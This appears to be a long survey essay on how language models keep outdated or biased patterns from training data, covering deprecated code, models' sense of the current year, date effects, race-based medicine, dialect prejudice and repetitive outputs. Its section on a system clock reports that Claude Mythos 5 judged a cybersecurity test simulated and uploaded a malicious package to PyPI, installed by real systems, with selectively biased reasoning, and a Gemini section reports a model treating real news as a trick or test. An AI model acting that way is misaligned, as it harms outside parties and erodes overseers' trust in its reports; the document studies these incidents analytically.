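| Model | After outdated code | After current code | All prompts |
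| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen, 350 million weights | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion weights | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion weights | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The overall rate in the last column depends on the mix of prompts, so it can't serve as a general rate at which models write outdated code. About 32% of the prompts came from outdated code, and the models mostly continued in the same style, so that rate came out near 32%. The first two columns are more informative because they separate the two kinds of prompt. The models chose a deprecated function in 9% to 18% of the relevant lines after current code, and in 70% to 90% after outdated code. The higher rate is a problem for anyone who uses a model to extend an old program.

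Wang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the six open models gave to the old and new function names. The old name was more probable after outdated code and the new one after current code. The models had therefore learned both functions, and the surrounding code largely determined which one they wrote. This context helps less when a function has only been renamed and the code around it looks the same before and after. They found that models generally used deprecated functions more often for libraries where the surrounding code was more similar before and after the change, but the comparison covered only eight libraries and had some exceptions.

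Newer models are much better at this, but functions that have changed are still harder for them than functions that haven't. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested thirteen models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three libraries for numerical work. The models had to fill in missing function calls, identify functions from descriptions and list the parameters of a function, meaning the inputs it accepts. These are the average scores for the best model of each family, plus GPT-5.5:

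| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The progress is clearest in identifying PyTorch functions from descriptions. GPT-4.1 scored 85 on unchanged functions and 60 on changed ones. GPT-5.5 scored 92 and 84, so the difference shrank from 25 points to 8.

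The models did worst on changed functions in the most recent versions. Cipollone and colleagues report that closeness to the models' knowledge cutoffs doesn't explain this. Programmers have had less time to write code with the newest functions, so those functions are probably rarer in the training data, much as Guan and colleagues suggested for new medical guidelines. Within the Qwen family, larger models scored higher, but their scores fell about as fast as the smaller models' scores towards recent versions. Three models showed the same pattern when tested with extended reasoning, which can't easily recover the name of a parameter that rarely appeared in the training data.

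### Telling the model which version to use

In the idealised example, a date in the question raised the probability of the new answer from 0.1 to 0.83. A version number ought to do the same for code. Cipollone and colleagues tested this and found that adding a description of the missing function to the surrounding code raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but also adding the library's version number hardly changed it. They conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious".

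That conclusion seems too strong for this task, because few of the remaining errors were clearly about versions. With the version number in the prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the right function for 90.4% of the changed PyTorch calls. It chose a different function that existed in that version in 5.1% of cases, a function that had never existed in 3.7%, and a function from another version in only 0.4%. The version number might still have helped the model choose between two functions that were both available.

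The parameter lists are better evidence. The models had to list a function's parameters from memory, given its name and a version number. For functions whose parameters had changed, 4% to 6% of the parameters that GPT-5.5 listed belonged to another version, compared with 7% to 12% for GPT-4.1.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which models had to write whole programs that would run with stated versions of several libraries at once. The best result for a first attempt was 27.8%, by GPT-4.1-mini. When the models only had to adapt a program that worked with other versions, the best result was 66.2%, by DeepSeek-v3, which managed 23.9% when writing from scratch. Difficulties other than versions surely account for part of these failures, since the programs combine several libraries and must pass every test. A stricter comparison, on a subset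 of the writing tasks, better isolates the models' reliance on older functions. A small Llama model succeeded 30.5% of the time when deprecated functions were allowed and 22.0% when they were not.

Information about changes made after a model's cutoff has to come from the context, unless someone edits the model's weights. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes made to libraries after December 2023 and gave them to eleven models with earlier cutoffs. With a short description of the change, 75% of the programs made some use of it, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures were 93% and 66%. Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their own code raised the share that ran to about 74%.

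The models had the most trouble with functions that kept their role but changed in some detail, such as a parameter. Even with the documentation, only 58% of the programs that adopted such a change ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that the old usage interferes most when the new one looks almost the same. This may be right, but the tested models were weak by the standards of 2026, and many of their errors were unrelated to old usage. Of the programs that did not adopt a change even under the best conditions, 16% used the old function, while 42% left out what the description required.

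### Is a model just an average of its data?

When the context gives no clue about the period, as with the undated question, a language model roughly averages its training data. But the proportions it learns depend on the context, which includes the text it has already written. Once it has written one line in an old style, the next line is more likely to be in that style too. This is one reason a model can write consistently modern code in one file and consistently outdated code in another, whereas averaging would produce the same mixture in both.

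Small changes of wording can therefore affect the answer even when they don't change the question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 46 models and 142 people a set of everyday questions about cause and effect. Minor changes to the prompts often led both to wrong answers, and the people were right only 71% of the time. Models and people also tended to fail on the same questions, and simple measures of how common the words were didn't fully explain this overlap.

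The output also depends on how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, so an old answer with probability 0.9 appears every time, and so would one with probability 0.51. Wang and colleagues used this method, which means that their rates count how often the old function came first and don't give its average probability. Most chat products pick at random instead, according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts them first:

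$$q_T(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z q(z)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the old answer's probability rises from 0.9 to about 0.99, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.75. A user who asks the undated question ten times at T = 1 has a 65% chance of seeing the new answer at least once.

Repeated attempts can help a lot when a program can check the results. On the adaptation tasks of Wu and colleagues, CodeGemma, a small model from Google, succeeded 13% of the time with one attempt and 50% with the best of five. DeepSeek-v3 improved only from 66% to 71%. Extra attempts can't help much if the right answer has almost no probability. DeepSeek-Coder, with 7 billion weights, solved none of the tasks that required a new program, whether it had one attempt or five.

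## Does a model know what year it is?

A language model has no clock, so unless its context gives the date, it can only infer the year from its training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model's verb tenses can imply one year while its answer to a direct question gives another. They also found that a prompt that corrects the answer usually leaves the tenses unchanged. Some commercial models have made a more troublesome mistake, treating correct dates and real news as signs of a trick or a test.

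### Verb tense and direct questions

The first of the study's two tests uses grammar. The researchers gave a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next word. A model that expects "was" is treating 1960 as past, and one that expects "will" is treating it as future. They repeated this for a range of years and took the first one in which the past tense was no longer ahead:

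$$\text{tense-based year} = \min\{\,y : P(\text{was, were}\mid\text{In } y \text{ there}) < P(\text{is, are, will}\mid\text{In } y \text{ there})\,\}$$

The test groups the present with the future because English can use the same verb form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model in the main comparison, these five words received more than 90% of the probability on average, so the test covers most of what a model might write. The same shift from past to present appeared with six other openings.

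In the second test, the researchers asked the model for the year directly, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They took the model's most probable answer to each and averaged the years. Base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is". I'll call the average the stated year.

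The researchers ran the tense test on 13 base models and compared it with the method of Cheng and colleagues, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best.

| Base models | End of training data | Tense-based year | Best-predicted Wikipedia version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia (three models), GPT-NeoX, GPT-J | September 2020 | 2019 or 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo, Falcon, RedPajama | January to June 2023 | 2021 or 2022 | June 2019 to March 2020 |
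| OLMo 2 (two models) | December 2023 | 2023 and 2024 | September and October 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (three models) | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 to November 2020 |

The tense-based year was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error slightly, to 0.75 years, although this version of the test dated the larger OLMo 2 model to January 2029.

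The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who were studying which version of a source a model knows best, not when its training text ends. The average error of 0.85 years is also less impressive than it looks. All 13 cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023, so answering "2023" for every model would have given an average error of about 1.15 years. The better evidence is that the two groups' answers don't overlap. The five models with 2020 cutoffs gave 2019 or 2020, and the eight with 2023 cutoffs gave 2021 or later.

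The test probably works because the prompt contains a year, so the large amount of older text about other years has little effect. Documents written before or during the year mostly use "will" or "is", and later ones use "was". Nearly all the documents about 2010 in a recent training set were written after that year, but writers have had little time to look back on the last year or two before the cutoff. The test therefore finds roughly the first year that the training text does not yet mostly describe in the past tense. This would also explain why it gave too early a year for eight of the models and too late a year for only one.

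Questions about facts don't have this advantage. The researchers asked OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. For 81% they gave a real but older answer, as expected of models that favour the most common answer in their training text. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and their remaining answers were closer to the cutoff.

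The tense test also stopped working when the prompt named an event but left out the year. OLMo 2's training data ended more than two years before the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, but the models still favoured the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The test therefore shows that the models link written years to verb forms, not that they have a general sense of what has already happened.

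### Where in training each year comes from

The developers of OLMo 2 publish its training data and several intermediate versions of the model, so the researchers could follow both years through training. OLMo 2 is pretrained in two stages, a large one on general web text and a smaller one on selected, higher-quality text, and then goes through supervised fine-tuning.

| | After first stage | After second stage | After fine-tuning |
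| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tense-based year, 1 billion weights | 2021 | 2023 | about the same |
| Tense-based year, 7 billion weights | 2022 | 2024 | about the same |
| Stated year, 1 billion weights | 2015 | 2011 | 2023 |
| Stated year, 7 billion weights | 2016 | 2016 | 2023 |

The tense-based year comes from pretraining. It jumped when the mix of text changed and then hardly moved. Counts of the training data show the same jump. When the researchers counted how often each tense followed the words "In [year] there", the past tense was the most common for years before 2020 in the first stage's data and for years before 2024 in the second's. A table of word counts would therefore do about as well on this test as the model.

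The model starts giving a consistent year only during fine-tuning. Before that, it gave different years for the ten prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years in one case, and its top answer had a probability of only about 5%. It also didn't just repeat the most common year in the pretraining data, which was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 50% to 60%.

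Fine-tuning might have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions, or because the example answers contain dates. To separate these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered examples. In one run, they removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model then gave 2021 for all nine prompts that it answered with a year, with a probability of 19%. In other runs, they kept the examples but added a constant to every four-digit number. When they added 200, the model answered that the year was 2223. So practice at answering questions is enough to make the model settle on one year, but the dates in the examples largely determine which year.

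The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the network. To study tense, the researchers ran the larger OLMo 2 model on pairs of prompts with different years and copied part of the internal activity at the last token of the year from one run into the other. Copying a single direction in that activity was enough to switch the tense in layers 4 to 22 (a network processes text in successive layers). Copying a random direction gave the other year's tense only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense. In the early layers, the swap worked over 90% of the time even with numbers from sums, such as 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". The network apparently first marks any number that looks like a past year and only later accounts for whether it is a date.

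The researchers found no such common mechanism for direct questions. When they switched off parts of the network, the parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those that mattered for "Date today:". The first token of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it was unrelated to time.

### Trying to change the year

The simplest way to correct a model's year is to write it in the system prompt. The researchers did this with the smaller OLMo 2 model for every year from 1900 to 2250. A version fine-tuned with a system prompt that named the year stated the exact target year 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training. The tense-based year matched the target only 1.7% and 1.4% of the time, respectively. It stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could match only targets in that range.

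The difference makes sense given how the model was trained. Fine-tuning included examples in which the system prompt named the year, and the model learned to give that year when asked. Its pretraining text contained little that would teach it to match verb tense to a stated year. Documents almost always continue "In 1995 there" with "was", and very few begin by stating that it is 1988 and then discuss 1995 as the future.

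The researchers also tried changing the weights in two ways. One was the fine-tuning with shifted dates described above, and the other was weight editing, which directly adjusts a small set of weights so that the model completes particular sentences differently. They made one kind of edit for the sentence "The current year is" and another for many pairs of years and tenses. The table gives five of their eight target years, with the stated year first and the tense-based year second.

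| Target | Year in system prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of stated year | Edit of tenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

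Editing the tenses brought the tense-based year within six years of each of the eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year moved that year but not the tense-based one. Applying both edits to one model might move both years.

van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no method reliably updates both years, and for distant targets that is clearly right. But no developer needs to persuade a model that it is 1988 or 2223. Developers need to move the year forward by a few years, and the one target of that kind, 2029, is also the one for which the system prompt changed both years exactly. One success could be luck, since the model's tense-based year was already free to wander a little, so I'd want to see more targets in the 2020s before drawing a conclusion either way.

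Results for other models are mixed. With the year in the system prompt, three models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family stated it correctly for every target. Their tense-based year matched it 0.6% of the time in the model with 4 billion weights, 1.1% with 9 billion and 53.3% with 27 billion. Google's Gemma 3 models show no steady trend with size. The tense-based year matched more often in the model with 4 billion weights (39.9%) than in the one with 27 billion (25.6%). All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

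### Side effects of a date in the prompt

A date in the system prompt also changes answers that have nothing to do with dates. Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date in a hidden preamble before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions and programming, and changed only this date. They used greedy decoding, so repeated runs with the same date gave identical text.

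Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. Total scores moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. The share of answers that switched ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's model to 15.9% for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face.

The date here seems to act mostly as a small disturbance that tips close decisions, and its effect doesn't mean that the models reason differently in different years. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Setting it to 1 January 1970 had no more effect than a random recent date. The disturbance matters most to researchers who compare individual answers. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used evaluation programs keeps the date fixed by default.

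### Gemini 3 and the news from the future

A model may be able to repeat the date in its prompt without accepting it as real. On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3, a day before Google released it. The model kept responding that the year was 2024, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, and Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes this to pretraining data that ended in 2024 and an initial lack of internet access. Once the model could search, it accepted the date and apologized. The episode drew wide attention, including Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025).

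Search didn't fully solve the problem. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question about who led the US Department of War, but its displayed reasoning had treated the news reports it found as satire or an alternate reality. In other cases, the model dismissed search results about newer AI models as speculation and treated the date in its prompt as evidence that someone was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who read only those might not have noticed the errors in its reasoning.

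A model can reach this kind of conclusion through sound reasoning from a bad estimate of the year. Suppose that it sees documents dated 2026, which are either real or part of a staged test. By Bayes' rule, the odds change like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{staged}\mid\text{date})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{date})} = \frac{P(\text{staged})}{P(\text{real})}\times\frac{P(\text{date}\mid\text{staged})}{P(\text{date}\mid\text{real})}$$

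In an example with invented numbers, a model starts with a 5% probability that its situation is staged, and one staged test in five would use the date 2026. If the model gives only a 2% probability that the real year is 2026, seeing that date raises the probability of staging to 34%. If it instead gives 2026 a probability of 40%, because people use models for a year or more after their training data ends, seeing the same date lowers the probability of staging to under 3%.

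A model with a late cutoff can still misjudge the year. In a September 2025 post cited by van Adrichem and colleagues, Simon Willison reported that Nano Banana, Google's image model, described December 2024 as the future, although the documentation gave its cutoff as June 2025. The reason may again be that the training data contains little from the last months before the cutoff.

### How fine-tuning answers pass on the doubt

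Old pretraining text is not the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on different answers also makes a considerable difference. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) reported this in June 2026 for three unwanted behaviours, including date confusion. The work came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work. To measure date confusion, the team asked models to summarize 800 documents dated 2026, and another model judged how often the reasoning or the answer expressed doubt that it was really 2026.

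In each run, the team fine-tuned the same pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of the open model OLMo 3, and changed only the answers. One set of answers was OLMo 3's own fine-tuning data, which other companies' models had written. The team generated one set each with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The date confusion persisted with Gemini's answers and largely went away with the other three sets. When the team mixed Gemini's answers with the OLMo ones at random, the confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

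They then looked separately at the 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date.

| Answers for the 734 prompts | Answers for the other prompts | Date confusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | OLMo data | Yes |
| OLMo data | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| None (prompts removed) | OLMo data | Still absent |

Replacing about 7% of the answers got rid of the behaviour, but deleting them barely helped. The replacements give the model hundreds of examples of accepting a date without questioning it. Deletion adds no such examples, and Google DeepMind suggests that the model then learns similar behaviour from the remaining answers. The team doesn't know exactly how. Some of those answers may contain mild forms of the doubt that the filter missed, or the model may pick up the doubt as it learns to imitate Gemini's general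 manner.

Reinforcement learning probably had little to do with it. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same Google DeepMind team compared released Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved similarly on most of the safety tests, though the team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

These results show that old text alone does not cause the disbelief. The pretrained model had read the same text in every run, but it doubted the date mainly after learning from Gemini's answers. The last two rows of the table are stronger evidence, because none of the fine-tuning answers in either run mentioned a date. If the model had simply fallen back on its pretraining, it should have doubted the date in both runs, but it did so only in the run with Gemini's answers.

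Pretraining still matters, because a model trained on plenty of text from 2026 would be unlikely to dispute the year. When the pretraining data doesn't cover recent events, fine-tuning affects whether the model accepts or disputes news about them. This fits the OLMo 2 results, in which the dates in the fine-tuning examples largely determined the year the model stated. The experiment also doesn't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit of disputing the year. If an earlier Gemini model wrote some of its fine-tuning answers, the habit may have passed from one generation to the next, and the first model to have it may well have learned it from old text.

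The habit may not be limited to Google's models either. In quick tests by a reader who replied to Google DeepMind, the company's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen3.5 model did. This is weak evidence, and Google DeepMind's own results suggest that models from different companies differ.

### A system clock as evidence of a simulation

In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a similar doubt about the date was part of the reasoning that led to a real attack. Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the model considered uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The model first reasoned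 that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the certificates that secured its connections and partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. It uploaded the package, and 15 real systems installed it.

In that first account, Anthropic largely accepted the model's stated reasons. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe they were in a simulation.

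The date was poor evidence of a simulation, though, because a real computer in 2026 also shows 2026. A model could take the date as a sign of a simulation only if it had already judged 2026 an unlikely year. In another of the incidents, the reasoning of an unreleased research model included the same idea, that the whole test might be running in a "FUTURE-DATED" replica of the world.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that retracted part of the first. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model said. It now described the model's reasoning as biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During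 the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the incident until shortly after the model had settled on its plan, then asked it how likely the target was to be real. The model answered 5%, citing a fake certificate chain and a simulated clock. When they asked why it was going ahead if there was a 5% chance of attacking a real system, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new information about the clock or the certificates.

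In other replays, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, this raised the share of runs in which the model reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it kept acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on a sincere mistake about the date and the certificates, one would expect it to stop more often as its doubts about the simulation grew.

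The date may therefore have been as much an excuse as a belief, but the evidence doesn't show that it was only an excuse. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route to the upload in every run, so it did respond to unambiguous evidence. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Replaying the incident and changing only the year on the clock would test more directly how much the date contributed.

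## Which errors, biases and habits does a model keep from its training text?

A language model can keep many kinds of errors, biases and habits from its training text, from a misread scan to a prejudice that its developers tried to remove. Some come from the age of the text, such as chatbots' use of medical formulas that doctors have since stopped using. Others come from the choice of documents, or from post-training, which can hide or strengthen a habit. These errors and habits could also spread back into society, because people read what models write and developers train later models on some of it, but there is much less evidence for this.

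### A scanning error that became a scientific phrase

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. The digitizing software had read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

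By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Elsevier had published one of them. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the publisher first defended the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The structures in that paper were bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction.

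Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the newest models they name. The researchers think Common Crawl is the most likely source, based on what developers have disclosed about their training data.

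This error comes from a bad scan of old text, and the text's age hardly matters. The phrase is very rare on the web, but almost nothing else follows the words that precede it in the scan. A model that predicts that document well therefore has to repeat the mistake.

The test is also limited because a model that completes a garbled 1950s paper with the phrase may never suggest it to a scientist who is describing a microscope. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, so people could spread the error without it. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems, which goes beyond their evidence. Developers could filter it out, although a simple keyword filter would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

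### Discredited medicine in chatbot answers

Doctors use an equation to estimate kidney function from a blood test. The first widely used equation, from 1999, took into account whether the patient was Black. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the justification that Black people have more muscle on average and calls it a misconception without evidence. The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*. This would raise a result of 18 to 20.9, above the cutoff of 20 at which patients in the United States generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant. A new equation dropped race in 2021. For lung function, the main European and American professional societies endorsed race-neutral equations in 2023, according to *Clinical Algorithms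 and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude between May and August 2023. They asked each chatbot nine questions, five times each, and two physicians checked the 180 answers for debunked claims about race. All four chatbots made such claims.

| Question | Answers in 2023 | Standing of the race-based claim |
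| --- | --- | --- |
| How to calculate kidney function | Failures from all four chatbots | Built into the standard equation until 2021 |
| How to calculate a Black person's lung capacity | Failures from all four | Built into standard equations until 2023 |
| Skin thickness in Black and white people | Errors from all four | Contradicted by measurements from 2000 |
| Brain size in Black and white people | No errors | Notorious as a racist myth |

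The errors in the first two rows seem to result largely from when the training data ended. For OpenAI's models at the time, that was mostly September 2021, the month the new kidney equation appeared, so nearly all the training text about the calculation described the old equation as correct. The false claim about skin is different, because better evidence had been available for two decades. The models probably repeated it because the myth was more common in the training text than the correction.

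Omiye and colleagues suggest that post-training may have helped correct some answers, particularly on sensitive questions with well-known misinformation online, such as how race relates to genetics. That could also explain the good answers on brain size, since human raters would probably recognize the myth, while few would notice an outdated kidney equation. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned race, but gave them about kidneys even when it didn't.

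Later studies have instead mostly tested whether a model treats otherwise identical patients differently by race. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, found mixed results in 11 studies. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, from 2026, GPT-5 showed no significant differences by race in its text-only diagnoses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed four between them. The researchers made 108 such comparisons, so about five would be expected to look significant by chance alone. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found more consistent but very small effects in Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice on dental X-rays, such as slightly more invasive treatment for Black and Asian patients than for white patients. Neither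 study repeated the 2023 questions, so they don't show whether current chatbots still give the old kidney equation.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Post-training can remove open prejudice and leave a hidden form of it in place. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and never mentioned race. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning. The researchers then asked what the writer was like and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, they calculated

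$$\text{association}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid \text{African American English text } i)}{p(x\mid \text{standard English text } i)}.$$

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with speakers of the dialect. Adjectives with high scores included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave mostly positive adjectives.

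The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. Training on human feedback had weakened the open prejudice but not the hidden kind, which was stronger in larger models.

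Psychologists have surveyed Americans' stereotypes about African Americans since 1933, and the models' hidden associations were closest to the results from before the civil rights movement. The models could still have learned these associations from modern text, which makes up most of their training data, because prejudice against African American English is still common. The surveys recorded what people were willing to state openly, which changed a great deal after the 1950s, so the match with older surveys doesn't show that the associations came from older text.

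A later test with German suggests that post-training had addressed race without removing the general habit of judging people by their dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) compared seven regional dialects with standard German. All the models tested linked the dialects with negative traits, and the bias was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when it only showed their writing. For African Americans, naming the group had made the bias disappear. The obvious explanation is that developers train models hard against open racism and much less, if at all, against prejudice towards speakers of dialects such as Bavarian.

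### The same metaphor from many models

Ask a language model for a metaphor about time and it will probably write that time is a river. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this sameness with 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a social media motto. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. Another model turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They compared two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

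$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

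Some of this similarity is expected, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. The comparison with answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, doesn't account for this. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and looked only at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Typical pairs still had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* notes that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

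The critics also repeated the time metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, compared with 90.2% of the original models' answers. The original study described a second, smaller cluster in which time is a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those answers. Time was also a favourable example, because answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

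Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river has been a standard metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A comparison would also have to distinguish one person's answers from those of many people. It matters little if one writer always uses the river metaphor, but it matters more if millions of people get their metaphors from a few models that all use it.

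### Why the answers are so alike

Human raters are one possible cause. In preference training, a common form of post-training, people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to write what they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a model that had only been pretrained gave it a higher probability.

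*Verbalized Sampling* works out what this taste does to a model. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training, and let the raters' reward be the answer's true quality plus α log π₀(y), where α measures their taste for the typical. A constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original probabilities. The best possible model under these assumptions is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{quality}(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

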